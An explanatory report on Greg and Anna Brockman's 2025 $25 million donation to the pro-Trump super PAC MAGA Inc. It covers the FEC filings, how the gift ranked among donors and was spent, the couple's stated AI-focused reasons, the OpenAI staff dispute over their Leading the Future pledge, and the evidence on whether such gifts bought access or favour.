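# Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. in 2025

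## What the campaign finance filings show

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. Some press accounts of the gift call Greg Brockman OpenAI's chief executive, but Sam Altman holds that position. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The gift became public at the start of January 2026, when MAGA Inc. reported it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency to which political committees report their donors and spending.

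Discussion of the gift usually turns to preemption, the constitutional principle that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In the AI debate, the word refers to the proposal to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Schouten (2026) reported for CNN, in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, that industry leaders, including OpenAI executives, argue that a patchwork of state rules would impede innovation. In December 2025, three months after the gift, Trump issued an executive order aimed at blocking states from enforcing such rules. The couple also gave $25 million in autumn 2025 to Leading the Future, a separate super PAC funded by AI industry figures, and many reports combine the two gifts.

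### How a super PAC can accept $25 million

Federal law lets one person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, but gifts to super PACs are unlimited because of two 2010 court decisions. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend on elections independently of a candidate, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt the candidate. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that gifts funding independent spending therefore cannot corrupt either, so Congress may not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently.

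MAGA Inc. is formally a hybrid committee with two accounts. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group addressed to the FEC that September, describes both. The "contribution account" takes money under the ordinary limits and may give to candidates, while the "non-contribution account" works like a super PAC. The contribution account has never received any money, so in practice MAGA Inc. is a super PAC. It registered on 7 November 2024, two days after Trump's election, and took over the leftover funds of Make America Great Again Inc., the super PAC that had backed him that year.

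The complaint challenges MAGA Inc.'s independence from Trump, which is the reason the group may accept a gift as large as $25 million. In August 2026 an interviewer described MAGA Inc. as a group that Trump's allies control, and Trump corrected him: "Not my allies, I control it." He made similar remarks in September. For more than twenty years federal law has barred officeholders from directing "soft money", meaning money raised outside the federal limits and source bans, and Campaign Legal Center argues that Trump has admitted to doing so. The allegation is against Trump, MAGA Inc. and the committee's treasurer, not the donors. If it is right, the reasoning that permits the gift does not fit MAGA Inc. well.

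The law requires super PACs to itemise every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, listing the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, the date and amount of each donation, and a running total for the year. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2025) for January to June, for example, has two entries for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one for $500,000 and one for $2.5 million, each with the note "non-contribution". The summary page can mislead because every line for contributions reads zero, while MAGA Inc. reports its entire $176.9 million under "other federal receipts".

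Because 2025 had no general election, MAGA Inc. had to name its January to June donors by 31 July and its July to December donors by 31 January 2026. Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* (2025) pointed out the first deadline shortly before it passed. Under this schedule, the Brockmans' September gift would have remained undisclosed until the end of January, but it became public on 1 January in a report covering 1 July to 22 December.

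The unusual closing date almost certainly results from a special election in Tennessee's 7th congressional district on 2 December 2025. MAGA Inc. spent $1.7 million to help the Republican, Matt Van Epps, who won, according to *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. A committee that spends on such a race must file a post-election report, which covers the period up to 20 days after the vote and is due 30 days after it. For the Tennessee election, those dates were 22 December and 1 January. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for the midterms has the same intervals, with the vote on 3 November, the reporting period ending on 23 November and the filing made on 3 December. The Tennessee race therefore made the Brockmans' gift public about a month early, 111 days after MAGA Inc. received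 the money.

### The size and rank of the gift

Lubin (2026), in *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*, drew on the contribution filings to report that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on the same day. SFGATE's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, also using the filing, dates the receipt to 12 September. Most news reports combine the two gifts and credit the total to Greg. Fortune (2026) made a worse error, writing that the Brockmans "each gave $25 million" to MAGA Inc. and citing the Brennan Center, which says the couple gave $25 million together. Fortune's version would total $50 million, the amount the couple gave to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future combined, which may explain the mistake.

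MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December, and the couple gave just under a quarter of it. The group raised more than $289 million in all of 2025, according to *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The couple gave about 9% of that total.

Three sources gave $56 million, or 55%, of the $102 million raised in the half-year: $25 million came from Greg Brockman, $20 million from Foris DAX, which operates the Crypto.com exchange, and $11 million from the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov. Singh (2026), who reported these amounts for Reuters on 2 January 2026, described them as "nearly half" of the total. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), published the same day, correctly has "more than half".

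Whether Brockman was MAGA Inc.'s "largest donor" depends on how one counts. For the second half of 2025 the label fits the couple, whose $25 million beat Foris DAX's $20 million. It does not fit either spouse alone. Taken singly, each gave $12.5 million and would stand behind Foris DAX and ahead of Sokolov. (Each of their two gifts was nonetheless bigger than any single payment from Foris DAX, which gave in instalments of $10 million or less.)

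Over a longer period, the couple was never the largest donor. The Brennan Center counted $305 million in receipts from the 2024 election to early February 2026, of which Foris DAX (Crypto.com) gave the most, $30 million. The Brockmans came next with $25 million, tied with the combined gifts of the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren. Because part of that combined total came from Energy Transfer, the Brockmans seem to have been the largest household donor on the list. They held that position until 16 March 2026, when Diane Hendricks, the chairman of a Wisconsin holding company, gave $25 million by herself. By September Foris DAX had given $35 million, and *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) called Crypto.com the group's largest donor. PaidForPolitics, a website that compiles FEC data, lists Foris DAX and Miriam Adelson as the biggest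 donors as of late November in *Who funds MAGA INC.?*

These rankings cover only donors whose names are public. In 2025 MAGA Inc. also took more than $21 million from Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump group that does not disclose its donors. Very large gifts were normal for MAGA Inc. By the Brennan Center's count, donors who gave $1 million or more supplied 96% of its money, and those who gave $5 million or more supplied 62%.

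### The couple's other federal giving

The MAGA Inc. donation was far larger than anything in the Brockmans' earlier record. According to FEC records cited by NOTUS, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. Lubin also reports a gift of about the same size in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman from North Carolina. Some accounts put the Clinton money at $5,400. Both figures can be right, since NOTUS was describing the largest single contribution and a donor in 2016 could give a candidate $2,700 for the primary and another $2,700 for the general election. Brockman's own half of the MAGA Inc. gift was about 4,600 times his $2,700 contribution. The Brennan Center had similarly noted that the couple had no history of political giving anywhere near the scale of their pledge to Leading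 the Future.

The available reports suggest, but do not establish, that the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. no more money in 2026. The group's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) filings for February, March and July itemise no gift from either of them. Those three months account for only about $40 million of the $170 million that MAGA Inc. took in during 2026 up to 23 November, so the Brockmans could have given in another month.

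### What became of the money

MAGA Inc. saved money for most of the year after the gift. Nearly all of the balances below, listed by date, come from its own reports.

| Date | Cash on hand |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | $23.8 million |
| 30 June 2025 | $196.1 million |
| 22 December 2025 | $294 million |
| 1 January 2026 | $304.4 million |
| 31 July 2026 | $403.5 million |
| 14 October 2026 | $164.3 million |
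| 23 November 2026 | $3.5 million |

By the end of July 2026, the group had spent only $12.5 million that year, while its bank deposits had earned about $4.1 million in interest. *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million* (Singh, 2026) reported in July that Trump's allies hoped to use the money for the midterms, but nothing obliged the group to do so. It could keep the cash for the 2028 primaries or give it to nonprofits such as Trump's presidential library, the Miami Herald explained in the spring, but it could not give it to Trump himself. The group's predecessor, Make America Great Again Inc., played no significant role in the 2022 midterms and saved its money instead, according to Fox News.

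The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 3 September that Republican leaders thought it was already too late to deploy the money fully, and that they suspected Trump, who had to approve the spending personally, of wanting to keep much of it for his own purposes. Later that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *MAGA Inc. sends $10 million to back Paxton in Texas*, the group made its first large outlay in a competitive general-election race, buying television and digital advertising for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate.

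MAGA Inc. spent $471.2 million in 2026 up to 23 November, $170.7 million of it after 14 October. Only $42.4 million of the year's total appears as independent expenditures, the category in which a committee must name the candidate it is helping or opposing. Much of the remainder went to other committees. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that No Going Back PAC, a Trump-affiliated group formed in September, received $265 million in all, and that Safety & Affordability PAC received about $61.5 million. Together, the two groups received more than two-thirds of the year's spending. MAGA Inc. also paid $31 million in the second half of October to a digital advertising firm, Momentum Digital Strategy, in support of Republican candidates, and nearly $25 million to a media buyer, Del Ray Media.

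The donation failed as electioneering. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 56 Senate seats and the largest House majority since 1990. MAGA Inc.'s biggest single target was James Talarico, the Democrat in the Texas Senate race. According to PaidForPolitics, it spent $30.1 million against him and $7.5 million for Paxton, but Talarico won. Of the $41.3 million that the site traces to general-election races with a declared winner, 1% backed the winning side. That tally excludes any spending by No Going Back PAC and Safety & Affordability PAC from their share of the money.

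MAGA Inc. pooled the Brockmans' $25 million with other donations, so their dollars cannot be traced individually. But the account held $3.5 million on 23 November, so at least $21.5 million of their gift had left it by then. The gift was a little over 5% of the roughly $459 million that MAGA Inc. raised from January 2025 to that date.

Committees must report to the FEC the date they received a contribution, but not the donor's reasons or when someone first asked for the money or promised it. MAGA Inc. did not have to record who spoke to the Brockmans beforehand or what either side said. The filings also would not show whether the Brockmans received a favour in return. Official acts are recorded separately, in executive orders and agency notices, and comparing their dates with the date of a gift shows which came first.

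## The Brockmans' reasons, and whether the gift was personal

Greg Brockman explained the couple's giving in a post on X on 31 December 2025, the day before MAGA Inc.'s report made the September gift public. He wrote that he and Anna had "started getting involved politically" that year, partly through contributions, to support American innovation and dialogue between government and the technology sector. Field (2026), in *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor*, also quotes his praise for Trump's and the administration's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community". He gave fuller reasons in an interview published by WIRED in February 2026.

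### AI before party

Brockman told WIRED that AI will be the most impactful thing humanity has ever created, and that making it benefit everyone is "the most important thing", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* quotes him from the same interview calling this mission "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". Someone who believes this has good reason to judge politicians by their stance on AI rather than their party.

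He also said that he was spending more on politics because the public is turning against AI. Gizmodo cites a September 2025 Pew survey in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about it. Politicians who promote AI may therefore lose votes. Brockman said he wants to support the small number who do it anyway, "really putting themselves out there" because they think AI is important for the country. The strongest version of his argument is that public fear could deprive people of an enormously beneficial technology and elected officials gain little by resisting that fear, so people who expect the benefits should help the officials who do resist it, whichever party they belong to.

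Trump fits that description. At a White House dinner in September 2025, the month of the gift, Brockman praised Trump's "optimism" in embracing AI and the huge building programme it requires (Goldman, 2025, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*). The couple's other giving also suggests that party matters little to them. Greg's largest earlier contribution went to Hillary Clinton, and Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties. That group started in August 2025 as a $100 million network backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead …*). It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them.

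The argument explains the gift to Leading the Future much better than the gift to MAGA Inc. Leading the Future chooses candidates by their position on AI, while MAGA Inc. exists to support Trump, who cannot run for president again. The $25 million therefore could not keep a pro-AI president in office, though it could reward him for his stance or help candidates he favoured, whatever they thought about AI. A defender could reply that the president has more power over federal AI policy than any member of Congress, so his political strength matters to anyone who cares about AI above all. That reason is coherent, but it means accepting everything else he does with that strength.

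WIRED raised a version of this problem with Brockman. In January 2026, after the interview but before its publication, federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during Trump's immigration crackdown. When the magazine asked Brockman for comment, he declined to discuss the killings directly and answered that "AI is a uniting technology" that can be bigger than current divisions. The reply fits his view that AI comes first, but it does not address whether a donor to a president's super PAC bears any responsibility for the president's other policies.

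Field sees a change in Brockman's views. In 2019 he co-wrote a blog post arguing that powerful systems are hard to change after deployment and that society should address the safety and policy risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, before anyone creates it. Six years later he was recommending a "growth-focused mindset". But in a July 2026 interview, *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* (Shontell, 2026), he said he liked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. "A vacuum slows everyone down," he said. The published transcript has no question about his donations.

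### Anna Brockman's part

Anna Brockman gave half of the money in her own name, and in his post, Greg described the decision to enter politics as a joint one. The Information's profile, *How Greg and Anna Brockman Became MAGA Megadonors*, also describes them as a couple who avoided the limelight until they decided to seek a place in national politics. They attended three White House dinners in autumn 2025, including a November state dinner for the Saudi crown prince, as well as Trump's Kennedy Center Honors.

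Vanity Fair profiled Anna a year later. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that profile, reports that people in the technology industry consider her an independent participant in the family's decisions and in OpenAI's work. One of them called her influential in her own right, not Greg's silent helper. She previously worked at the file-storage company Dropbox and the venture capital firm Basis Set Ventures, and her interest in AI comes largely from her own experience of seeking medical care. In the profile, Greg describes the couple as donors who care about a single issue, AI.

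This makes it unlikely that Anna merely lent her name to half of her husband's gift. But it is unclear from the summary which of them proposed giving to MAGA Inc., or whether she had reasons of her own. The available reports quote only Greg on why they gave. InternetUA puts the couple's fortune at almost $30 billion. The $25 million was less than 0.1% of that, so they could easily have afforded it without help from OpenAI.

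### Whether the gift can be separated from OpenAI

OpenAI says the couple's political giving has nothing to do with the company. Attack of the Fanboy reported this position in February 2026, in an article about both gifts, and OpenAI set it out at length on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, had no employee-funded political committee, and would be open about any change. It said employees may donate to political groups or advise them, but when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

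In that statement, OpenAI discussed only one recipient of the Brockmans' money, Leading the Future. It wrote that it neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It did not mention MAGA Inc. or Trump, but its general statement that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" also covers MAGA Inc., which is a super PAC.

The events of the previous week explain the omission. On 28 May, Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. People accused OpenAI of funding Leading the Future, and Brockman replied the same day that the money came from him and Anna, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI was therefore answering a complaint about Leading the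 Future's lobbying rather than about the Trump gift, which by then had been public for five months.

The evidence supports OpenAI on who paid. The filings list Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, and nobody has produced evidence that company money went to either group. Nor did OpenAI's leaders give to Trump's super PAC as a bloc. Gizmodo found that Sam Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman. (Altman had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election.)

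Most critics argue that a gift from a donor's own money can still serve the donor's company. SFGATE's report, *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, treated the MAGA Inc. donation as part of OpenAI's attempt to win favour with the administration. In autumn 2025 Brockman was leading the company's data centre programme, to which OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion by early November, according to Goldman. Favourable federal policy would help that programme whether or not he had it in mind when he gave the money. By August 2026 his authority had grown and he was running OpenAI day to day, although Altman remained chief executive, according to a report in The Verge cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter.

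OpenAI's head of marketing, Kate Rouch, has also used the MAGA Inc. gift to defend the company. Katie Miller, a pro-Trump activist married to the president's adviser Stephen Miller, attacked OpenAI as "Woke AI" for hiring a former aide to Hillary Clinton and to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Rouch answered on X that "it is not true that all OAI execs are anti-Trump liberals" and cited the Brockmans' $25 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations*. Her reply shows a senior executive treating the gift as useful to OpenAI's reputation with Trump's supporters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was purely private, though it isn't evidence that the couple gave for OpenAI's sake.

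Critics also cite evidence that concerns only Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, joined early conversations about founding that group, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo cites. A Washington consultant told Goldman that Brockman is "not super-independent from Sam" and does not cross Altman on company strategy, but added that Brockman puts his money in places Altman might not. The consultant was speaking in November 2025 or earlier, before the MAGA Inc. gift became public, so these remarks only weakly support the theory that Brockman gave to Trump's super PAC on the company's behalf.

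OpenAI has a good case that the MAGA Inc. gift came from the Brockmans personally, and no one has shown that the company asked for it. Its case that the gift doesn't affect OpenAI is much weaker. Brockman conceded that his giving to Leading the Future did affect the company.

### The staff dispute and the dropped pledge

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, half from each of them, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Several accounts treat the promised money as already given. The Information, for example, reports that the couple gave $50 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc. The couple never made the second payment, so the $50 million figure is twice what they are known to have given Leading the Future.

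Some OpenAI employees were already uncomfortable with the donations in February 2026. WIRED found that staff accepted the need to deal with policymakers, but some thought the donations were larger than the company's business interests required. Brockman responded that OpenAI had never had full agreement on anything, according to Attack of the Fanboy. These employees were judging the gifts partly as business spending, even though Brockman and OpenAI called them personal.

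On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the company's statement, Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. According to the Wall Street Journal, employees criticised the donation to Leading the Future (LTF) as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

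Employees were also spending their own money against Leading the Future. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Bores lost his primary in June. In July, a group of employees announced more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to counter Leading the Future.

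Much of this money seems to have come from one person. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.48 million supporting Bores (Center for Political Accountability, 2026). If his Guardrails gift is part of the total announced in July, his colleagues contributed only a small share of it. The donations show that some staff felt strongly, but they are poor evidence of how many employees objected. His $200,000 gift to Guardrails Alliance was under 1% of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future.

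Brockman did not announce his decision. The New York Times revealed it on 30 September, quoting the June message, and the Wall Street Journal also reported that he had backed out. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarised both reports the next day, and Lovely's account followed on 2 October. The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times. Guardrails Alliance attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but as a rival of Leading the Future, it had an interest in that explanation.

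Brockman seems to have had doubts before the June argument. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so the payment was already more than two months late when he wrote to staff. According to the Journal, he said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes his June message at greater length, including the line "I've been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it." It sounds as if he wanted to repair the situation and had been thinking about it for a while.

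These signs do not rule out Lovely's view that employees forced Brockman to back down. The press had reported staff discomfort by February, before the payment was late, and that discomfort may have made him hesitate. The reason he gave in June was the effect on the company and its staff. He did not tell staff that opposing strict AI regulation had been a mistake, and the words "at this time" left him free to give again.

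### Objections to the MAGA Inc. gift

The dropped $25 million was for Leading the Future. The Brockmans had already paid MAGA Inc. in full, and there is no report that they promised the group more, so employees had no future payment to stop.

Some staff appear to have objected to the Trump gift. The discomfort WIRED described in February concerned all the couple's donations, including the $25 million for MAGA Inc., but the available accounts do not separate the two gifts or quote an employee criticising the MAGA Inc. donation specifically. The objections reported between June and October, and the employees' counter-donations, concern Leading the Future and its campaign against AI regulation. In January, several OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking technology companies to cancel their contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and condemn its conduct. Field mentions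 the letter in explaining why the Trump gift was attracting new attention, but its demands did not concern Brockman's donations.

Brockman does not express regret about giving to MAGA Inc. in any of the available reports. He defended his political spending in February, during a consumer boycott over the gift, and in June he apologized only for the trouble that Leading the Future had caused. The couple seem to have stayed on good terms with the president. In October, according to InternetUA's summary of the Vanity Fair profile, they attended a private dinner with Trump and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Florida.

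## The argument that the gift bought access or favour

Many critics of the MAGA Inc. donation believe that Greg Brockman was paying for the president's goodwill. Some claim that the money gave the Brockmans access, meaning chances to talk to Trump. Others claim that it won favourable decisions for OpenAI or the AI industry. There is better evidence for access than for favours.

### Why critics suspect a purchase

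Brockman had never made a large political donation before September 2025, and OpenAI's leaders had business reasons to want a friendly president, whatever they thought of his politics. Fortune's *Trump tech dinner full attendee list* (2025) noted that the Defense Department had recently awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract. Sam Altman had also thanked Trump for supporting Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project with SoftBank and Oracle.

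The choice of recipient adds to the suspicion, because Trump cannot run again. According to the Brennan Center, Joe Biden was the only earlier president to attract much super PAC money after winning. Groups supporting him raised $57 million, when he was widely expected to seek re-election. MAGA Inc. raised more than five times as much for a president in his last term. Donors who mainly wanted Republicans to keep Congress could have given to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC aligned with House Republican leaders. NOTUS found that it raised about a quarter as much as MAGA Inc. in 2025. Critics infer that many donors cared more about pleasing Trump than about winning elections.

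Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist who gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in autumn 2025 after 30 years as a Democrat, told NOTUS that donating brings no special privileges "except sincere thank you". She cited immigration and voter ID as her reasons for switching. Donors have an obvious reason to deny receiving special privileges, but her claim may be true. Brockman had favoured light regulation before he donated, so he may simply have backed a president whose AI policy he liked.

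Trump's own remarks support the critics' argument. On 4 September 2026 he told reporters in the Oval Office that MAGA Inc.'s funds were "my money that I control". Asked how he decides what to spend, he said: "I sit down and I say, 'let's do this, let's do that.'" Campaign Legal Center quotes the exchange in its complaint. Trump also put the balance at close to a billion dollars, more than twice what the group had reported.

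If Trump controls the money, a gift to MAGA Inc. is nearly as useful to him as a gift to his own campaign, and he has a similar reason to feel grateful. His control would also help explain why the money is valuable to a president who cannot run again, since he can choose which Republicans to help and so keep power over his party. According to Campaign Legal Center, the ban on officeholders directing soft money exists partly to stop them "becoming beholden" to large donors.

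Trump made the remark a year after the Brockmans gave, and he was talking about spending, not about what donors receive. But he had been helping MAGA Inc. raise money since returning to office. The complaint says he regularly headlined its fundraisers, including candlelight dinners at Mar-a-Lago and events with a six-figure entrance fee. He very likely knew who his largest donors were.

### What happened to other donors

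Using FEC records, NBC News found a dozen people who had suddenly become major donors. Each gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million in late 2024 and 2025, more than they had ever given to any other federal recipient. The Brockmans' gifts fit this pattern. So did a $1 million gift in December 2024 from Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, Lubin reported. In April 2025 Palantir won a $30 million contract from the immigration agency ICE to track deportations.

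NBC picked the dozen donors by their giving history, not by what they received afterwards, which is an advantage over most reporting on the subject. But a dozen is a small group, and some of them would have done well anyway. Palantir, for example, had been a government contractor for years. Isolating the effect of the money would require comparing these donors with similar executives who gave nothing, and Lubin describes no such comparison.

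Two donors in Lubin's report had relatives facing prison. One of them, Isabela Herrera, gave $2.5 million in December 2024, while her father, a banker, faced charges of trying to bribe the governor of Puerto Rico. In May 2025 a Trump appointee at the Justice Department overruled career prosecutors and authorised a misdemeanour plea deal, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Raw Story's *Banker's daughter floods MAGA PAC with millions*. Herrera gave another $1 million in July, and Trump later pardoned her father. A department spokeswoman said no donation had influenced the plea deal.

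The other donor, Elizabeth Fago, gave $1 million in April 2025, and Trump pardoned her son for tax crimes within weeks. She had reportedly spoken to the president at a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago. A White House official said that her plea as a mother, not her money, had moved Trump. Even if so, the fundraiser gave her a chance to plead with him that most prisoners' mothers never get.

The Brennan Center's February 2026 analysis separates donors who received an individual benefit from those whose industry gained. The first group includes Herrera, Fago and several people who joined the administration, such as Jared Isaacman, who became head of NASA, and Warren Stephens, who became ambassador to Britain. Each of those two gave $2 million. (Presidents of both parties have long made donors ambassadors.) The Brockmans are in the second group. The Brennan Center says only that the AI industry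 has favoured Trump's stance on AI policy, and it names no benefit to the couple.

CNN examined every donor of $1 million or more in one monthly filing and found that at least four of the five had federal contracts or were trying to influence federal policy, according to Political Wire's *Who is cutting $1 million checks to MAGA Inc* (2026). CNN called the evidence "circumstantial" but the list "long". Because CNN included every such donor in the filing, it could not pick only the suspicious names. However, an interest in federal policy does not show that a donor received a favour, and most people who can spare $1 million own businesses that federal policy affects.

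Crosby and Sims made the broadest case in the newsletter Popular Information on 29 September 2026, describing donors who were seeking favourable treatment or had recently received it. For example, Extremity Care, which sells very expensive bandages, gave $5 million in February 2025. Six days later Trump criticised a pending rule that would have stopped Medicare from covering its products. The administration delayed the rule in April and eventually withdrew it.

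Other cases on their list are weaker. The venture capitalist Phillip Sarofim gave $1 million in August 2026, and less than three weeks later a federal bank increased its loan to a satellite company he had backed. But the company had already announced the original financing in January. The head of QOL Medical, a drug company, gave $1 million after receiving a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and by July the agency had not acted on the letter. Regulators are often slow, so six weeks without action is weak evidence of favour.

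Crosby and Sims acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but argue that the cases form a pattern. However, they selected cases in which donors did well. MAGA Inc. had dozens of million-dollar donors, and nobody has published a full count of those who wanted something from the government and failed to get it. With that many donors and thousands of federal decisions each year, some donors would get favourable decisions soon after giving just by chance.

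### Crypto.com and Reynolds American

Crypto.com runs prediction markets, where customers trade contracts that pay out based on events such as football results. Nevada considers the sports contracts gambling. In October 2025 a federal court refused to stop the state from enforcing its rules against the company. Michael Selig, Trump's nominee to chair the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told senators the next month that he would respect the courts' decisions on the issue.

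Crypto.com's parent company gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 23 January 2026. Six days later Selig announced that the CFTC was reconsidering its part in pending cases, and on 17 February the agency filed a brief supporting Crypto.com's appeal, according to Popular Information's *Days after $5M donation, Trump administration backs Crypto.com in lawsuit*. In April the CFTC sued several states to stop them from restricting prediction markets.

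Selig's change of position is stronger evidence than the 25 days between the gift and the brief. Campaign Legal Center lists four large payments from Crypto.com's parent between the start of 2025 and January 2026, so up to a quarter of the days from January 2025 to the filing of the brief fell within 25 days after a payment. With payments this frequent, a favourable brief could have followed one this closely by chance.

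The CFTC may have had other reasons for its support. Two of Crypto.com's competitors, Kalshi and Polymarket, had taken on Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser, and in October 2025 Trump's own media company announced a prediction market venture with Crypto.com. The president's family therefore had a financial interest in the industry apart from any donation. Crypto.com has denied that its political activities were connected to the Securities and Exchange Commission's earlier decision to close an investigation of the company, according to PBS's *How a Trump business deal with a crypto firm exposes potential conflicts*.

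The agency's support did not win the case. Three Trump-appointed judges ruled against prediction markets in August 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump judges deal a massive blow to his own allies* (2026). Law360's *Prediction Markets Ask Justices To Settle Sports Wager Split* reports that Crypto.com has since asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that lets Nevada police some sports contracts.

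The Reynolds American case is stronger because reporters know about a conversation that took place after the gift and before the decision. A subsidiary of the tobacco company gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 30 April 2026. On 2 May a senior Reynolds executive and two lobbyists had lunch with Trump at his golf club in Jupiter, Florida, and complained about the FDA's rules on vaping. Executives from Altria, another tobacco company, also attended. Trump interrupted the lunch to call Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, who did not answer. Trump then called two other senior health officials and complained to them, according to New York Times reporting described in Mediaite's *Trump's FDA Reversed Policy on Flavored Vapes*.

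On 8 May the FDA issued guidance that could let major tobacco companies sell flavoured vapes. Makary, who had resisted approving them, resigned four days later. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee (2026), called the sequence a quid pro quo, a payment in exchange for a specific official act. The Times found "no definitive evidence" linking the guidance to the lunch, the donation or particular lobbying.

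In *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*, a White House spokesman told KFF Health News that evidence about helping adults quit smoking had guided the policy. Trump had also campaigned in 2024 as the man who "saved" flavoured vaping, so the $5 million gift in 2026 cannot have created his support for it. But the same Reynolds subsidiary had given $10 million to a group supporting that campaign, so tobacco money may still have influenced his position. He also owned tobacco shares, including up to $1.64 million in Philip Morris.

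The lunch makes it likely that Reynolds influenced what Trump did that day, though the company might have got the meeting without the latest $5 million. No one has reported anything comparable about the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc., such as either of them asking Trump for a particular decision.

### The Brockmans' access to Trump

Greg and Anna Brockman both attended the White House dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025, eight days before MAGA Inc. received their money. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026), a profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, lists other occasions. The White House invited Greg to the Stargate announcement in January 2025, and in November he was one of about fifty American executives at the dinner for the Saudi crown prince. He also reportedly travelled with Trump to Japan. The profile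 dates that trip to November, but Trump visited in late October.

The couple therefore had some access before they gave, and so did OpenAI. Altman had a long private meeting with Trump in June 2025, three months before the gift, and then joined him at a dinner for his top donors, according to To Vima's *How Sam Altman outfoxed Elon Musk to become Trump's AI buddy*. As the head of a leading AI company, Altman did not need a $25 million donation to get the president's attention. Critics can reply that the money was meant to keep or deepen this access, especially since Trump had been close to Altman's rival Elon Musk until that June.

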